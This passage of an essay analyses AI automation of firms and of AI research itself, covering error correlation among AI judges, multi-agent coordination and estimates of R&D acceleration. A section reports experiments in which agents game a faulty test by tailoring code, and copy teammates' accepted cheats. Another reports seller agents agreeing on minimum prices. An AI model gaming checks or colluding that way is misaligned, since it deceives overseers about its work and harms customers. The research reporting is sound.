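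Reviewing a random sample of cases protects patients less directly than reviewing every case. Suppose 1% of renewals are wrong. Physicians would have to review about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If they reviewed 10% of renewals, the AI would have issued about 3,000 by then, about 30 of them wrong. This may be acceptable for refills of a familiar drug, where a pharmacist might still notice a problem, but not for starting chemotherapy.

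Even after the review shrinks, prescriptions in the second pilot carry a licensed physician's name. The state's permission also lasts only one to three years. Utah is therefore reducing the human work in this task much faster than the human responsibility for it.

### When every worker is a copy

Replacing people with AI can also create weak links that a human organization doesn't have. In Anthropic's shop, a second AI agent acted as Claudius's chief executive. This agent cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model.

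Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The number of independent opinions that k judges provide is approximately

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39 in the main test, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the judges had made independent errors, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

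People's errors overlap too, but less. Kohli's comparable estimates for human judges range from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions. Kohli counted the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The models are also older than the best ones of late 2026. Newer models' errors may overlap just as much, though, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. On one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

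Suppose an AI worker makes a serious mistake in 5% of jobs. If a checker misses 10% of these mistakes, 0.5% of all jobs still contain one after checking. If the checker misses 60% because it tends to overlook the same mistakes as the worker, the figure rises to 3%. A firm may therefore want to keep a person as the final checker, even one who is less accurate on average than an AI checker, provided the person notices mistakes that the AI checker would miss.

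Copies can also strain shared resources when they all do the same thing. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents sharing a limited computer system sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. In another, agents competing as sellers soon agreed on minimum prices. An AI-run firm that did this could break competition law without anyone telling it to.

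Groups of agents also don't always share information well, although easy communication should be one of their advantages over people. Anthropic gave each of four agents some of the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, and let them discuss it. For most models, the group chose the best option only 17% to 36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts almost always found it. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, managed about 85%. A firm could often avoid the problem by giving one agent all the facts, which is much harder to do with people.

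### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy each other's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to particular tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it tailored its code to make the faulty test pass.

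In some experiments, agents could see a record of their teammates' code, which labeled each submission as accepted or rejected.

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted by the automatic check | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, reviewed by another AI and almost always rejected | 34% |

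The figures come from several experiments, but Vaid also changed only the label on an identical cheat and found that agents copied it much more often when it was marked as accepted. Agents seem to treat the label as permission. They also learn a method that works from seeing the cheat, which may be why many copied it even when it was marked as rejected. So even if an AI reviewer catches nearly every cheat in a firm, other agents may still copy the cheats if they see the rejected work.

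Vaid tested a larger organization by building 12 networks of 256 agents and setting up one agent in each to cheat. Each agent saw the work of six neighbors, without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% cheated by the last round. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

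How the agents behave also depends on the model. Most of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If every worker is a copy of the same model, good conduct can spread through the whole firm as easily as bad, so the choice of model matters more than any single hire does in a human firm.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. We don't know how often such cheating would start in a real firm, or whether false invoices would spread the same way. But sales and completed orders are also imperfect checks on a firm's agents, and if one agent finds a way around them, the rest could copy it.

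Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Starting each job with a fresh agent may also help. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem, 70% cheated on the next. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had not seen a cheat. But agents that share less of their work also learn less from one another, and Trammell expects shared learning to be one of the main advantages of automating many jobs together.

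## How far have AI laboratories automated their own research?

AI laboratories are likely to be among the first organizations to run without people. Almost all their work happens on computers, they can use their strongest models before anyone else, and they compete to improve those models quickly. By late 2026, AI wrote most of the new code at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but people still directed most of the work.

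### Which stages still need people?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six stages, using a list from Epoch AI. The last column of the table combines OpenAI's account with Anthropic's.

| Stage | What it includes | Who did it in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to study, what to continue, where to spend computing power | People |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Mostly people, though AI can propose experiments on a question they set |
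| Build | Code and datasets | Mostly AI, under human direction |
| Run | Training and testing models, keeping hardware working | AI watches runs and fixes faults, people decide whether to scale up or stop |
| Analyze | Results of experiments | Both, with people judging which results to pursue |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | Both, with AI's part growing |

OpenAI describes this work much as Kremer's model does. It says models improve "when all the steps go right together", and a failure at one step can hold up the rest. The company expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

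By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' running time for every workday of their own. Before June the figure was below one. Running time is an imperfect measure of output, since agents can spend it writing code that nobody needs. Planning made up very little of the text that agents produced, but this is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a decision may take one sentence even when the code to test it takes thousands of lines.

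In six months of OpenAI's data, people had to step in at least once in more than half of AI's successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Much of that success therefore depended on human help. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

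Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76%, though another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). We would expect this figure to be much lower than 80%, because writing code is only one stage of research.

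Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The models improved, but these results don't show that AI chooses better than researchers do, because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

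Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Automated review can't yet completely replace human reviewers. In a test on past code changes, Anthropic found that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its Claude website.

### Did AI speed up Google DeepMind?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

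The 88% figure doesn't measure how much human work remains. If people spend as long as before on each change they help with, and no time on the others, they can complete about 14% more changes. If AI also halves their time on each change, they can complete 2.3 times as many as before.

A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree with the October report. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs without people.

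Both statements could be true, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster. If new ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year to keep improving at the same rate. Suppose it needs 50% more effort this year but has only 20% more staff. AI would then have to make each person 25% more productive to keep the index on its old trend.

The statements also cover different periods. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, so Kavukcuoglu could consider models newer than Argon. But faster releases needn't mean faster progress, since a company can release smaller improvements more often. DeepMind's October statement is better evidence of the rate of progress because it relied on measurements.

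### How much faster is Anthropic?

After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR staff estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the main estimate to 1.4.

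*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in AI R&D to AI. Outsiders can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

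These findings could be consistent with DeepMind's. An acceleration of 1.1 times, the bottom of METR's range, would be hard to distinguish from steady progress. The two companies also use different indexes, and Anthropic may benefit more from AI.

A separate estimate starts from code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated how much more research this would allow. If coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, code output has grown by a factor of M, and σ between coding and other work is 1, each researcher's output grows by a factor of

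U = M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, this is about 2.8. The result hardly changes with σ:

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Growth in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

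When σ is low, researchers move their time from coding to whatever is holding them back. To produce eight times as much code, they would then have needed AI to make coding far more than eight times faster, which would also have freed a great deal of time for other work. When σ is high, they spend more of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that Anthropic's staff now spend very little time coding. At 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated from GitHub data, AI would have to make coding about 270 times faster. But AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. If it uses 1.8 times as many, a speed-up of about 30 times would be enough at that σ. Allowing for longer code, and for AI being less helpful with the most important code, Kwa estimates that a researcher's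 output has grown by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1.

Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to have been as useful as having everyone work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. The developers in METR's first trial also thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

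### Two proofs that a computer could check

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s, but nobody had written all of it in a form a computer could check. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in that form in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

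The company Axiom Math then did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the work in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

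A few people could direct so much work because a program checked every step. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time. Without checks, the proof is correct only 37% of the time. If a program catches every faulty step and the agent tries again, the finished proof is always correct and takes about 1,001 attempts. Even an agent that is right half the time would need only about 2,000 attempts, provided it can eventually do every step.

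Exact statements also let agents work in parallel. One agent can use a result while another is still proving it, because the statement is already fixed. People mainly have to make sure that the definitions and the final theorem match what mathematicians intend.

Both projects had a known goal and a published human proof to follow, and a failed step did little harm. Most work lacks these advantages. A company choosing a product, for example, has no program that can reject a bad choice within seconds.

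Some AI research can be checked with tests. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass the same tests. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the average speed-up rose from about 3x to about 52x. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up.

In a more open-ended project, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the strong model's ability that this supervision recovered, from 0% (the weak model's own performance) to 100% (the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers). Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000, or about $22.50 an hour.

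The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Testing an idea at full scale can be much slower and more expensive than getting an excellent score in a small experiment.

### Will computing power be the next bottleneck?

A laboratory with unlimited AI researchers would still need computers to test their ideas. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that AI's effect on research depends on how many research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If testing each idea takes as much computing power as before, thinking of ideas faster will eventually add little to that progress.

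Tom Davidson and co-authors argued in 2025 that improvements in AI software could nevertheless lead to further improvements without more computers. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software again. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, progress accelerates when r is above one. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the last, while at r = 0.8 it takes 19% more. Davidson and co-authors thought r was probably above one.

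This simple version of the loop leaves out experiments. We can include them by using the formula for σ from the two-task example, with research labor and computing power as the inputs. In the table, labor has a weight of 55% and computing power stays fixed.

| σ between labor and computing power | Research output with 10 times the labor | With 100 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
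| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.8 | 3.0 times | 6.6 times | 24 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 13 times | no limit |
| 2.6 | 5.1 times | 41 times | no limit |

Existing estimates hardly narrow this range. In a 2025 analysis, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version gave a σ of about 2.6, which suggests that AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. Another version, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, gave a σ of about zero, which suggests that they couldn't make up for it at all.

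Better judgment is one way for labor to replace computing power. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a week and 5% of them lead to an improvement. More ideas of the same quality would still yield five improvements a week, but an AI that could pick ideas that work 15% of the time would raise that to 15 with the same computers. Davidson and co-authors also expect that AI will run smaller experiments and that more efficient software will let the same chips run more of them. How far labor can replace computing power therefore depends partly on how good AI becomes at judging ideas, which is one of its weaker skills.

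The same question affects how we read METR's results. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that an AI model's capabilities depend on both training compute and software. For capabilities to grow twice as fast through software alone, software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally and that σ is 1, so research labor would have to become roughly four to nine times as productive. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra thinks the figure might now be about ten.

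That is much higher than Kwa's estimate, but more computing power for experiments could explain the difference. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but laboratories also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more computing power too. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

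labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, progress speeds up by that factor too. Software could then improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast with only 2.5 to 3 times as much effective labor, which is close to Kwa's main estimate. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. For example, multiplying METR's 80% by labor's weight of 55% gives 44%. This argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, so direct data on its experiments could overturn it.

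If σ were 0.5, extra labor alone could make software progress at most 2.2 times as fast. Progress as fast as METR's main estimate would then also have required more computing power for experiments, or some other source of speedup. If σ were higher, AI labor could explain more of the acceleration.

Some direct evidence suggests that computing power is already scarce. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power those models used for one type of training fell by 59% in a week. Its researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run, because they moved other work onto the freed chips and made up for about 85% of the drop. Still, according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

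The supply of computing power is also growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which in Tadepalli's model would multiply research output by about 1.6 a year even with no added labor. Computing power can therefore limit how much AI labor adds without stopping progress.

### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

On November 13, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

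The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer, with a median estimate of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In 2025 Erdil had argued that AI progress needs more computing power and data as well as more research effort, so automating the researchers wouldn't remove every limit on the speed of progress.

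Patel's 2030 forecast is for AI that matches the best experts, while Erdil's 2040 forecast is for automating all work. The two conflict less than they appear to, because AI could match every expert years before there are enough computers and robots to replace everyone.

Patel's argument is strongest for the parts of AI research that resemble mathematics, such as making training code faster. It is weaker for deciding which small result deserves an expensive test, because progress on problems with checkable answers doesn't show that AI can make that decision well. If AI learns to make that decision well, OpenAI's researchers should need to step in much less often on long tasks. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress, so Erdil's later date could be right even if Patel is right about AI researchers.
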